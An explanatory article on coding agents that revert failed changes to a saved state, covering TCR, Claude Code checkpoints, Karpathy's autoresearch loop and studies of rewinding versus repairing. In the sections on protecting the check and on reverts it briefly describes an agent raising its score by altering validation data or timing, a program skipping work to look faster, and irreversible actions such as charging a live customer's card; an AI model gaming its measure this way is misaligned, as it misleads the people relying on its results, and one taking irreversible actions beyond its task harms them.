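# Coding agents that revert failed changes: trial and error as a way of verifying code, and its limits

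## What is a coding loop that reverts failed changes?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. People use them to fix bugs, add features, and tune programs to run faster or predict better. Agents get many of these changes wrong. When a change fails, the agent can keep working on it until it is right, as most programmers would, or it can restore the code to exactly how it was before the change and try again.

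In a coding loop that reverts failed changes, an agent changes the code, and a check, most often a set of automatic tests, accepts or rejects the change. The loop keeps accepted changes and always discards rejected ones. An attempt runs from the saved state of the code to the decision to keep or discard the change. Since an attempt may take only a few minutes of computing, a loop can run dozens or hundreds of them. No single attempt has to be careful work, provided that the check catches the bad ones, so getting the code right depends mostly on the check.

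### Tests, commits and branches

A program is text in files, and so are the tests programmers write for it. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and passes if the result matches the answer the programmer expects. A project's tests together form its test suite, which a computer can run without anyone reading the code. The suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to write down.

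Reverting depends on version control, software that keeps the history of a set of files. Nearly everyone now uses Git. To save a state worth keeping, a programmer makes a commit, which is a permanent snapshot of the files with a short message. Third Bit's *Using Git On Your Own*, a lesson for beginners, explains that a programmer who has spent an hour or two on the wrong approach can go back with a single command. The usual command is `git reset`. A branch is a separate line of commits that leaves the main version of the program alone, so people use branches for changes that may not work out. GitByBit's tutorial *History* has learners create a branch called "experiment", add commits to it, and then discard them all with a reset.

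Git restores only the files it has been told to track. It leaves everything else in the folder as it is, and it can't undo changes outside the folder. A checkpoint is any saved state of the files, and sometimes of the agent's conversation as well, that a tool can restore. A commit can serve as a checkpoint, and some coding agents also save their own checkpoints automatically.

### One bug fix, step by step

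Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more and charges £4 on smaller ones. A customer complains that an order of exactly £50 was charged for delivery. The test suite already covers orders of £30, £49.99 and £80, and all three tests pass. The shop's programmer adds a fourth test, for an order of £50, which fails, and hands the problem to an agent. The loop then runs like this:

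1. The agent commits the code as it stands, new test included. This is the state it will return to.
2. It finds the line responsible, which grants free delivery `if total > 50`, and changes the 50 to 49.
3. It runs the four tests. The £50 order now goes free, as it should, but so does the £49.99 order, and the test for that one fails.
4. It resets the code to the commit from step 1. The line reads `total > 50` again.
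5. It makes a second attempt from the restored code and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". All four tests pass, so it commits the result, and that commit becomes the saved state for whatever comes next.

The reset in step 4 removed the edit from the files, but the agent could still have the failed test's output in its conversation, which is a strong hint about what to try next. As the examples below show, some systems keep this record when they revert the code, while others discard it too, so the agent starts again with no memory of the failure.

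Attempts can also run in parallel. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system for improving machine-learning models that tries several candidates at once, each in its own copy of the code branched from the current best version. That version doesn't change until every trial in the round has finished, so the system can discard a candidate by not adopting its branch.

### Test && commit || revert

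Programmers had a strict form of this loop before coding agents existed. Kent Beck, a programmer long associated with writing tests before code, describes how it came about in Increment's *Testing the boundaries of collaboration* (2019). While teaching at a code camp in Oslo in 2018, he showed participants his habit of making a small commit each time the tests passed, so that he could easily get back to a working state. One participant, Oddmund Strømme, pointed out that, by symmetry, he should revert the code whenever the tests failed.

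Beck hated the idea, since one small mistake would make all his changes since the last commit vanish. It was also cheap to try, so the group wrote it as a single command:

`python sample.py && git commit -am "working" || git reset --hard`

Beck and his group called the workflow "test && commit || revert", or TCR. Here `&&` means "if that succeeded, do this next" and `||` means "if it failed, do this instead". The first part runs the tests, the second commits, and the third discards every change to tracked files since the last commit.

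The effect on their own programming surprised them. At first they retyped the lost change and lost it again. Then they began to break changes into smaller steps, which put less work at risk, and ran the command whenever they were unsure whether they had broken something. In the more familiar practice of test-driven development, the programmer writes a failing test, writes code to make it pass, and then tidies up. Under TCR, a failing test cannot stay in the files while the programmer works on making it pass, because the next run would delete it along with any other uncommitted changes. XP123's *TDD, TCR, and Frequent Commits* notes that programmers often push forward after a mistake even when they are supposed to back up, and treats each forced revert as evidence that they understood the code less well than they thought.

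So Beck valued the rule largely for the habits it gave people. An agent loses only computing time when its work disappears, and it has no obvious equivalent of the frustration that pushed Beck's group towards tiny steps. The part of TCR that carries over to agents is the gate, which lets nothing stay in the code unless the tests pass. Thoughtworks' *TCR (Test && Commit || Revert)* (2025) lists the workflow as one to try and describes it as worth evaluating as teams experiment with generative AI for building software. Researchers in automatic program repair had arrived at a similar gate by a different route, building systems that generated candidate patches and kept those that passed the tests.

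### Three forms in use

In the least automated form, a person both checks the changes and reverts them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before every prompt the user types. A user who dislikes the result can open a menu, pick an earlier prompt, and restore the code, the conversation, or both. Restoring only the code leaves the failed attempt in the agent's conversation history. Restoring both removes it from the conversation the agent continues with, which may be what the user wants if the agent had been pursuing a bad idea. Anthropic describes the feature as a quick way to recover within a session and tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

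In a second practice, a person still judges the result but doesn't intervene while the agent works. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025), based on interviews with Anthropic staff, includes this advice from the Data Science and ML Engineering teams under the heading "Treat it like a slot machine". They commit their state, let the agent work alone for 30 minutes, and then either accept the result or start over, without trying to fix a poor one. They use the method for tedious, medium-sized jobs, such as resolving conflicting edits or reorganising files in ways too complex for an editor's macros. They say starting over often has a higher success rate than correcting the agent's mistakes.

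The slot-machine advice that Anthropic popularized, to start over rather than repair a failed attempt, is based on the company's experience with its own product, and Anthropic gives no count of successes. Not all of its teams work this way. The RL Engineering team uses a "try and rollback" method with frequent commits. It first lets the agent attempt a whole feature from a short prompt, which it estimates works about one time in three. When that fails, the team guides the agent more closely instead of just trying again. The API Knowledge team advises treating the agent as a partner to iterate with. So even within Anthropic, it is an open question whether starting over works better than repairing.

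The third form removes the person from the loop altogether. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published a small project in which an agent tries to improve the training of a language model overnight. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lays it out, three files matter:

- `prepare.py` prepares the data and computes the score. Nobody changes it during the search.
- `train.py` contains the model and the procedure that trains it. The agent may change anything in it, and may change no other file.
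- `program.md` holds the instructions to the agent, in plain English. The human writes and revises these.

Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes and then measures its validation bits per byte, which shows how well the model predicts text kept out of its training. Fewer bits per byte means better prediction. Karpathy fixed the training time rather than the number of training steps so that a large, slow model and a small, fast one can be compared fairly, but this makes results from different machines incomparable. He expects about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night.

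The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a third-party description of the project as of 28 March 2026, describes the procedure the agent is instructed to follow. The agent creates a new branch and runs the unmodified code to get a baseline. It then changes `train.py` to try one idea, commits the change, runs the training and logs the score. If the score improved, the agent keeps the commit. Otherwise, it reverts the commit and tries the next idea. If a run crashes because of a simple mistake such as a typo, the agent may fix it and run the training again, but if the idea is fundamentally broken, it logs a crash and moves on.

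Only improvements remain on the Git branch, but autoresearch's instructions require the agent to log every experiment with the status "keep", "discard" or "crash". The log file is deliberately untracked, so resetting the code does not erase it. Each run is limited to five minutes, but according to the reference guide the agent is to continue the search indefinitely, so a person has to end it. Fortune (2026), reporting on what the analyst Janakiram MSV named "the Karpathy Loop", instead mentions a stopping criterion among the instructions.

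The check here also differs from a test suite. The delivery fix only had to pass its four tests, whereas an autoresearch experiment has to beat the best score so far, so each success raises the score that the next experiment must beat. If scores vary by chance from run to run, the loop can keep a change that only scored well by luck. In a larger version that Karpathy ran on eight processors, Garry's List reports that the loop kept 29 improvements from 276 experiments, discarding about nine in ten.

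Others soon applied the pattern elsewhere. Willison (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, and a colleague released a plugin that brings autoresearch to another coding agent. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a doctor's request into a medical-imaging model through up to 30 rounds of changes. Its rule is a little stricter than "keep what isn't worse" because it also discards changes that only equal the best score. The researchers also hold back a set of test images that the agent never sees, and use it once, after the search ends.

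In these research loops, the agent uses its failed attempts to guide later ones. Zhao and colleagues keep every modification, successful or not, available to the agent. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must reread its entire research log, including rejected ideas, at the start of every session. On long projects the log became too large for the agent to attend to usefully, so the researchers had it write a condensed document of lessons to read alongside the log. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to economic forecasting. Its agent logs each result before deciding whether to keep the change, so an interruption right afterwards cannot lose the record.

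### Why the loop appeals

The most obvious reason is time. A programmer who discards an afternoon of their own work has lost that afternoon, but someone who discards half an hour of an agent's work may have spent that half-hour on something else. An engineer quoted in Fin's *What we're learning from engineers getting the most from Claude Code* says "Iteration is cheap" and recommends deleting a mess and trying again rather than labouring over a perfect prompt.

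The RL Engineering team estimates that a first attempt succeeds about one time in three. If every fresh attempt has the same chance and failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, in three attempts and about 91% in six. In practice, failures are probably related, because the same model meets the same difficulty each time, so the true gain will often be smaller. Repetition helps only if the agent can do the task at all and someone or something can pick out the successful attempt.

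Each attempt is cheap but still costs money. In the Hacker News discussion of *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025), one commenter remarked that the slot-machine advice is easy to give for employees who do not personally pay for half an hour of computing. The objection is fair for someone on a tight budget. It has less force when the alternative is half an hour of a programmer's attention. In either case, the saving depends on how many attempts a task needs.

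The other attraction is that checking is often easier than writing. In a large program, finding the line that mishandles a £50 order may take a while, but running four tests takes a moment. The difference is even greater in autoresearch. Hardly anyone could work out by reasoning alone which of a hundred adjustments to a model will make it learn more in five minutes, but anyone with the right machine can train it for five minutes and look at the score. When checking is easier, it is practical for an agent to guess. Anthropic's tips for experienced Claude Code users rank giving the agent a way to check its own output above every other practice.

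Checking code is not always easier than writing it. A test suite can confirm that a delivery charge is correct much more easily than it can confirm that the code is secure, or that another programmer will understand it next year. A person may have to judge these qualities by reading the code, which can take as long as writing it did.

### What the loop needs

The loop works only if the check rejects wrong changes. If nobody had written the shop's test for an order of £49.99, the agent's first edit, which moved the threshold from 50 to 49, would have passed every remaining test. The loop would have committed it, and the shop would have begun giving free delivery on orders between £49.01 and £49.99. This is a false pass, a wrong change that the check accepts. The loop reverts only what the check rejects, so the mistake becomes part of the saved state from which later attempts begin.

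A check that produces a score also needs protection from the agent, which may be able to raise the score without doing the job. Autoresearch therefore puts the scoring code off limits. The reference guide explains that if the agent could alter the validation data or the timing rules, it could get a better number by changing the measurement without improving the model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) names the individual settings and functions that the agent must not change in its version of the task. When the goal is speed, protecting the timing code isn't enough, because a program that skips part of its work also finishes sooner. In its guide to the technique, the software firm Software Mansion therefore calls for a robust test suite as well as a measurable goal, so that the agent can discard changes that are fast but wrong. It also recommends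 making one change at a time, so that people can tell which change affected the score.

The loop also depends on a revert that restores everything that matters. For the delivery bug, that is one line in one file, which Git can restore. Claude Code's own checkpoints cover less than Git does, because they miss files that the agent changed through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can move, delete or rewrite files. Some of an agent's actions don't change the project's files at all, so reverting the files can't undo them. Suppose that the agent had checked its first edit by placing a £49.99 order in the live shop, and that the shop had charged a card and emailed a receipt. The reset would restore `total > 50`, but it wouldn't refund the charge or recall the email.

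## When is it better to revert than to repair?

Whether an agent should repair a rejected change or revert it comes down to what each option costs and how often it succeeds.

### Cost per success

Suppose a fresh attempt takes *c* units of work and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the agent reverts to where it began, so the average total work *E* satisfies *E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*p*. If one attempt in three succeeds, the agent needs three attempts on average.

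Suppose a repair takes effort *r* and works with probability *q*. An agent that tries the repair once, and reverts if it fails, spends *r* + (1 − *q*)*c*/*p* on average. This is less than *c*/*p*, the average for reverting immediately, exactly when *r*/*q* < *c*/*p*. So a repair is worth trying only if its effort divided by its chance of success is lower than the same ratio for a fresh attempt.

Suppose an attempt takes 30 minutes of computing and succeeds one time in three, so a success takes 90 minutes on average. One attempt has just failed a single test, and a repair would take 10 minutes. If the repair has a 25% chance of working, repairing takes an average of 40 minutes per success, and the agent should try it. If that repair fails, the next one may have only a 5% chance, which means 200 minutes per success, and the agent should revert. A 10-minute repair breaks even when its chance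 of working is one in nine. The 30 minutes already used don't count in this comparison, because the agent can't get them back either way.

Nobody knows *p* and *q* in advance, and an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to *p* once the agent has failed. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents and found that repeated attempts at a task mostly end the same way. On a scale where 1 means that they always do, every combination of model and agent software scored at least 0.71. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects with tests for each fix. The agent solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never. Those 28 tasks account for 224 of its roughly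 384 failed runs, so nearly three in five of its failures were on tasks it never solved. Reverting gains nothing on such a task, even if attempts take little time or compute, unless the agent gets new information.

### Why a failed state is hard to repair

The chance that a repair works tends to fall as a run goes on. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose tests check only the machine's final state. The researchers collected 1,794 runs on 89 tasks by seven models from 2025, each used in three agent programs. A language model drafted labels for each of the 1,184 failed runs, and two people decided the final versions. The labels mark the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the researchers saw no correct recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble.

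Half of the failed runs contained the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without any output. The agent took this for success and wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when Git could not save the work because that folder had no repository.

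Unverified assumptions were the most common cause of decisive errors, at 31%. An agent with a wrong diagnosis will often notice that something is wrong but fix something else. Each repair could look sensible by itself even though it rested on the same mistake. Agents followed this pattern in 24% of the failed runs, taking a median of 21 further steps, and those runs account for 39% of all steps taken after the point of no observed recovery.

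A mistake that stays in the conversation continues to affect the agent's work, because a language model chooses its next step based on everything in its context, including its own earlier conclusions. Correcting the agent is not always enough. *Wink* (2026) examines coding agents that receive corrective instructions in the middle of a task. The most common reason for failed recoveries, at 37%, was that the agent ignored the instructions.

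Restoring the files does not correct an agent's mistaken belief, so *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) recommends reverting only when a change of state can remove the obstacle. Conversely, an agent that has deleted a file or dropped a database column may fully understand its error and still be unable to recreate what was there.

### Rewinding the files and the conversation together

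In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that restores both the conversation and the files in the project folder. The system saves a checkpoint of both before each action the model takes. An agent that decides it is stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each one. It picks one and writes a note about what it has learned, such as an idea that turned out to be false or an alternative to try.

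AgentRewind then undoes later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It also cuts the conversation back to the same moment, which removes the failed steps, and adds the note along with any notes from earlier rewinds. It does not undo network requests or other effects outside the project folder.

To test it, the researchers made MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements in a fixed order, and the agent can't see the list. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that the work fails, and the agent may try again. A run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one. The researchers compared several ways of responding to a rejected submission, and also tested three of them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the percentage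 of tasks completed.

| After a rejected submission | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

With GPT-5.4, rewinding raised success on MettleBench from 62.2% to 87.8%. Its advantage was modest on tasks agents normally finish quickly and much larger on long ones. The researchers also tried preventing errors instead of undoing them, by having a small second model block any action it judged unsafe. That version completed only 34.1% of the tasks with GPT-5.4.

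A more direct test compared repairing with reverting, starting from 50 runs that had already failed. The researchers made two identical copies of each failed state, gave each copy to an agent, told both agents that the previous approach had failed repeatedly, and let only one of them rewind. The agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for those that could only continue. By the cost-per-success rule, continuing would be better here only if a try with rewinding cost almost four times as much as a try without it.

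Removing one part of the system at a time gave these success rates with GPT-5.4, against 87.8% for the whole:

- 43.9% when AgentRewind restored the conversation but left the files as they were.
- 65.9% when it restored the files but left the conversation as it was.
- 51.2% when it restored both but carried no note back.

Two of these are worse than not rewinding at all, which gave 62.2%. An agent whose conversation has been rewound but whose files have not is mistaken about the current state of the project. The result without notes may partly reflect the researchers' choice to run the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely continuation. An agent that returns to the same conversation with nothing added is therefore likely to repeat its choice. With more randomness, the note might matter less.

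MettleBench suits this kind of tool. The same researchers built the benchmark and the tool, and many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, although every task can be solved without reverting. The agents had no limit on time or computing, so the success rates in the table don't show how much of either a success took. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which others designed, the gain over continuing was 4.4 percentage points, or about four of its 89 tasks.

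### What a full restart throws away

Much of the practical advice favours starting over, as some Anthropic teams do with their "slot machine" method. In a forum post, *Have the agent detect when its attempted fixes are failing*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports more success from resetting to the state before the prompt than from letting the agent build on its failed attempts, and asks for a feature that does this automatically. A reply suggests making the feature configurable, for example with a limit of two tries.

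The AgentRewind experiments support this advice on one benchmark and contradict it on the other. On MettleBench, full restarts beat continuing by 16 points with GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they lost by 8 points, completing about 63 tasks compared with about 70 for continuing. The restarted agents had notes on every earlier failure, but they no longer had their finished work.

One MettleBench task illustrates the loss. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical image files, then produce a catalogue of the images. The folder included six deliberately malformed files, which had to stay unchanged so that the repaired library would still reject them.

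- The agent that continued repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid ones. It later made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with 9 of 10 requirements.
- The agent that restarted got the original files back each time and lost its library repairs each time. Over 26 restarts it failed in varying ways, and it finished with 8 of 10.
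- The agent that could rewind made the same mistake with the setting. It went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, which kept the repairs and restored the six files. Its note recorded what the wrong setting did, and it met all 10 requirements.

Starting over after a failure is inefficient on long tasks. Suppose a job has ten parts and an agent gets each part right 80% of the time. An attempt at the whole job succeeds about 11% of the time, so one success takes about nine full attempts on average, or 93 parts' worth of work. If the agent can check each part and save a checkpoint after it, it repeats only the part that failed and does 12.5 parts' worth of work on average. This calculation assumes that failures are unrelated and that each check catches every error. A medium-sized job of the kind that Anthropic's teams describe has less finished work to lose, so starting over may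 well be the right choice.

An agent can also start a new attempt but keep the old edits. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) proposes this for attempts that a small monitoring model predicts will fail, because the edits may contain progress while the old conversation contains the faulty reasoning. Srinivasan and colleagues report that carrying the edits over raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without them gave 66.8%. This seems to conflict with AgentRewind's poor results when it left the files alone. The results probably differ because an abandoned bug fix often leaves useful code behind, whereas MettleBench agents often leave damage. Whether to keep the files depends on whether they contain useful code or damage.

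### Agents that spoil a correct fix

An agent can also throw away good work without reverting anything. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs by seven models in three agent programs with the fixes the projects had adopted. They then examined 914 failed runs of one program on SWE-bench Verified. In each, the agent had edited the right functions but submitted wrong code.

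In 39.7% of the 914 runs, the agent reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept changing it without settling. The researchers call this coherence collapse. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. In the other 97, it wrote something close to the adopted fix and later spoiled it, typically six steps later. The 39.7% figure depends on how much overlap with the adopted fix counts as close, and other reasonable thresholds gave between 36% and 56%.

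In five runs, the agent's code at one point matched the adopted fix exactly. One of these runs concerned a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that applied a length check to text fields with no maximum length. The model Qwen3-32B wrote the correct fix at step 34. Fourteen steps later it made the same change again, but replaced a larger stretch of text and deleted a neighbouring line that the text field needed. The researchers ran the benchmark's tests on the five intermediate versions, and all five passed.

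A loop that committed each passing state would have kept these fixes. Kent Beck's "test && commit || revert" rule includes that step, though it is easy to miss when the rule is called "revert". But only five of the 914 runs had such fixes, and the researchers estimate that this remedy could recover at most 30 of the 97 near-correct runs. They also used tests written for each bug, and an agent facing a new bug would not have such a test unless somebody wrote one first. Testing after every relevant edit can multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. The added time is negligible for the delivery-charge example, which has four tests, but serious for a suite that takes an hour.

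The back-and-forth editing occurred in 52.9% of the longest quarter of runs and 10.5% of the shortest quarter, probably because the editing itself made runs longer. Agents spoiled near-correct fixes about equally often in runs of every length, so a rule that only limits how long an agent may work would not prevent this.

### How far back to go

The most recent checkpoint is often the wrong one to return to, because an earlier step may have caused the failure. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the installation of everything a project needs before its code will run. An agent setting up a program called DataHub installed the wrong version of Node, which runs JavaScript, in its seventh command. The installation succeeded, and the problem appeared only at the fourteenth command, when the web interface would not start. Going back one command would leave the wrong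 version in place, while starting again would throw away the first three commands, which were fine.

HerAgent divides the setup into blocks of commands, each with one purpose, such as installing a language or the project's dependencies. It checks each block and saves a checkpoint if the check passes. When a block fails, HerAgent first tries to repair it. If the repair works, HerAgent adds it to the setup script and reruns the block from the previous checkpoint before accepting it. If an earlier block seems to have caused the failure, HerAgent goes back to the checkpoint before that block, repairs the block and reruns everything after it.

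The researchers tested variants of the system with GPT-5.4 on 54 projects, giving each three tries. HerAgent set up 90.7% of the projects. A version that worked one command at a time and recovered by undoing commands set up 53.7%, and one that rewrote the whole script after each failure set up 46.3%. Dividing the script into eight arbitrary chunks gave 48.1%, so checkpoints help most when they fall between meaningful stages of the work. Repairing in place, one command at a time, gave 77.8%, well above the result for undoing commands, so a revert that doesn't reach the cause can be worse than a repair.

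Repairs also leave unintended changes behind. When HerAgent made repairs without writing them into the script, its success rate fell to 25.9% because the fixes existed only on the machine where it had been working. Rerunning a repair from a clean checkpoint exposes this problem.

Across four benchmarks, HerAgent went back several blocks in only 20 runs, 14 of which succeeded. On three of those benchmarks, a rollback took between 10 and 38 minutes on average, compared with at most 5 for a local repair. Under the cost-per-success rule, the agent should therefore try the local repair first, as long as it stops in time. On the largest benchmark, failed projects had gone through an average of 7.2 local repairs, compared with 2.1 for successful ones.

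### When to stop, and what to remember

The evidence is against abandoning an unfinished attempt on a hunch to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several kinds of predictor, including a small language model, on what agents had done in their first 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). By then, the agent had run a test in nearly 90% of the runs in their main collection. The predictors had some success in telling easy tasks from hard ones, but they did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

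The researchers used the recorded runs to simulate abandoning the less promising half at that point and starting again, within a total budget of 75,000 tokens. The success rate fell in all four settings, from 46% to 42% in the main one and from 29% to 21% in another. Each new attempt had to read the project again with less of the budget left. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold, continuing the original runs produced more successes and used fewer tokens.

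Stopping a run early and starting over can raise the success rate if the agent's chances of success are known. Shen and colleagues measured these chances by resuming 47 failed runs from many different points, about 331 times per run. They then compared the success rate from each point with that of a fresh start on the remaining budget. In 30 runs, a fresh start looked clearly better at some point. When they restarted the agent there, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued. This measurement is impractical in ordinary work, and asking an AI model to find the mistake instead made results worse. Restarting where any of four models placed the first mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points. The two newest models also reported mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs.

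It is better for an agent to decide whether to revert or repair after a check fails than when a change seems to be going badly halfway through. After a failed check, a short repair is often reasonable, since 71% of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* had recovered from at least one error. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Easy errors are quicker to fix, so a five-step limit would not by itself make agents better at recovering. But an agent that is well past five steps and still failing the same check has good reason to think its diagnosis is wrong, and should revert rather than try another variation of the same repair.

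How far to revert depends on when the wrong idea arose, which is often before any code changed. In 35 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the agent's chance of success fell most at or before its first edit, usually when it was only reading. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library, and its chance of success dropped from 28% to zero. Restoring the files would not have helped. The conversation also has to go back to a point before the mistaken conclusion, while checked work that doesn't depend on that conclusion should stay.

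The agent needs to keep a short account of what it tried and why it failed, ideally with new information to guide the next attempt. In *PAUSE* (2026), a second model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a new plan. Resuming the work from that record uses 33–41% fewer tokens than restarting. How many failures the system recovers depends heavily on which model writes the plan.

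## Do more attempts make the accepted change more reliable?

More attempts raise the chance that some change passes the check, but on any one task they don't affect how likely a passing change is to be correct. Over a mixture of easy and hard tasks, allowing more attempts usually means that a larger share of the accepted changes are wrong.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a loop gives an agent one task, starts every attempt from the same saved code, and keeps the first attempt that passes. The attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not alter the chances of the next. Each attempt has the same three chances:

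- *p* is the chance that it is correct.
- *s* is the chance that it passes if it is correct.
- *f* is the chance that it passes if it is wrong, which would be a false pass.

Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *p*, a correct attempt passes with probability *s*, and a wrong attempt passes with probability *f*. The chance that an attempt passes is then *a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. In *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. Both chances grow with *n*.

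Accepted accuracy, the share of accepted changes that are correct, behaves differently. For the loop to accept a change on attempt *k*, the previous *k* − 1 attempts must all have failed the check. The chance that this happens and attempt *k* then passes is (1 − *a*)ᵏ⁻¹*a*. The chance that it happens and attempt *k* is both correct and passing is (1 − *a*)ᵏ⁻¹*ps*. Dividing the second by the first cancels the factor for the earlier failures:

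accepted accuracy = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Neither *k* nor *n* appears in the result, so a change that passes on the hundredth attempt at a task is exactly as reliable as one that passes on the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a loop that makes all its attempts and then picks at random among those that passed.

The table compares a task on which half of the attempts are correct with one on which 1% are. In both cases, the check accepts every correct attempt (*s* = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.05). The 5% is an assumption, since measured rates vary a good deal between models and test suites.

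| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt passes | 52.5% | 6% |
| At least one of 20 attempts is correct | over 99.9% | 18% |
| At least one of 20 attempts passes | over 99.9% | 71% |
| The accepted change is correct | 95% | 17% |

On the hard task, going from one attempt to twenty raises the chance that the loop accepts a change from 6% to 71%, but most of the additional accepted changes are wrong. The chance of ending with a correct change rises from 1% to 12%, and the chance of ending with a wrong one rises from 5% to 59%. Someone who watches only the pass rate will see a large improvement and miss the increase in wrong changes.

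A pass multiplies the odds that a change is correct by *s*/*f*, here 20. Even odds become 20 to 1, or 95%, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 20 to 99, or 17%. The same check can therefore be good enough for one task and nearly useless for another, depending on how likely a change was to be correct before the check.

A check can also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which is about reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 made a check reject correct work, which then lost credit, and only 2 let wrong work through. One of those two gave full marks to a 134-line fluid-dynamics program that had no grid and only evaluated the solutions printed in the specification. False passes like this can limit what repeated attempts achieve.

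If a check has no false passes, false rejections only lead to more attempts. If it has some, false rejections also lower accepted accuracy, because they reduce *s*/*f*. For example, a check that rejects half of the correct attempts and still accepts 5% of the wrong ones has an accepted accuracy of 91% on the easier task and 9% on the harder one.

### Why a late pass deserves less trust

A loop in ordinary use works on many tasks, and nobody has marked which are hard. Suppose half are like the easy task above and half like the hard one, with the same check. The number of failures before a pass is now evidence of whether a task is hard, because easy tasks usually pass early and hard ones don't.

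| First pass comes on attempt | Chance that the change is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 34% |

After five failures, the chance that the task is hard has risen from 50% to 97%. The sixth attempt is no worse than a first attempt at the same task, but the task is probably hard, and most passes on hard tasks are false.

When the limit on attempts rises from one per task to twenty, the share of accepted changes that are wrong rises from 13% to 37%. The loop accepts a change for nearly every easy task within a few attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where five in six accepted changes are wrong.

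Real tasks don't split perfectly into two groups with nothing in between, but they can come fairly close. When Shen and colleagues ran an agent repeatedly on the same tasks, it solved most of them either every time or never. Iyengar reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, succeeds in 27% of its attempts at the problems in one collection. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128.

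A project should therefore record how many attempts came before each accepted change and review late passes more closely. But the formula assumes that attempts don't influence each other. If an agent learns useful information from its failures, such as which file contains the bug, its chance of being correct rises and a later pass can deserve more trust. If it learns only what the tests check, *f* may rise instead.

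Rerunning a check on the same code differs from making a new attempt. Some tests are flaky, passing or failing by chance on identical code. A wrong change that passes a flaky check 5% of the time has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five runs, so rerunning the check raises *f* itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system that reruns a check until it passes will accept many changes that passed only by chance. It recommends recording each rerun separately, with the versions of the code and the check, so that people can see how many runs a pass took.

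### Can a weaker model catch up by trying more often?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tested whether a small model that makes hundreds of inexpensive attempts is a good substitute for a large model that makes one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan first posted the paper in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests per exercise. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The study used the original tests as the check and the extended ones as hidden tests. Code that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false pass. Code that passed both counted as correct, so the true results would be worse if the extended tests also missed bugs.

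They collected at least 200 attempts per exercise from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 per exercise on MBPP+. For Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed, they collected 1,000 per exercise on HumanEval+. They excluded exercises whose two sets of tests conflicted or whose reference solutions caused errors, which left 150 in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+.

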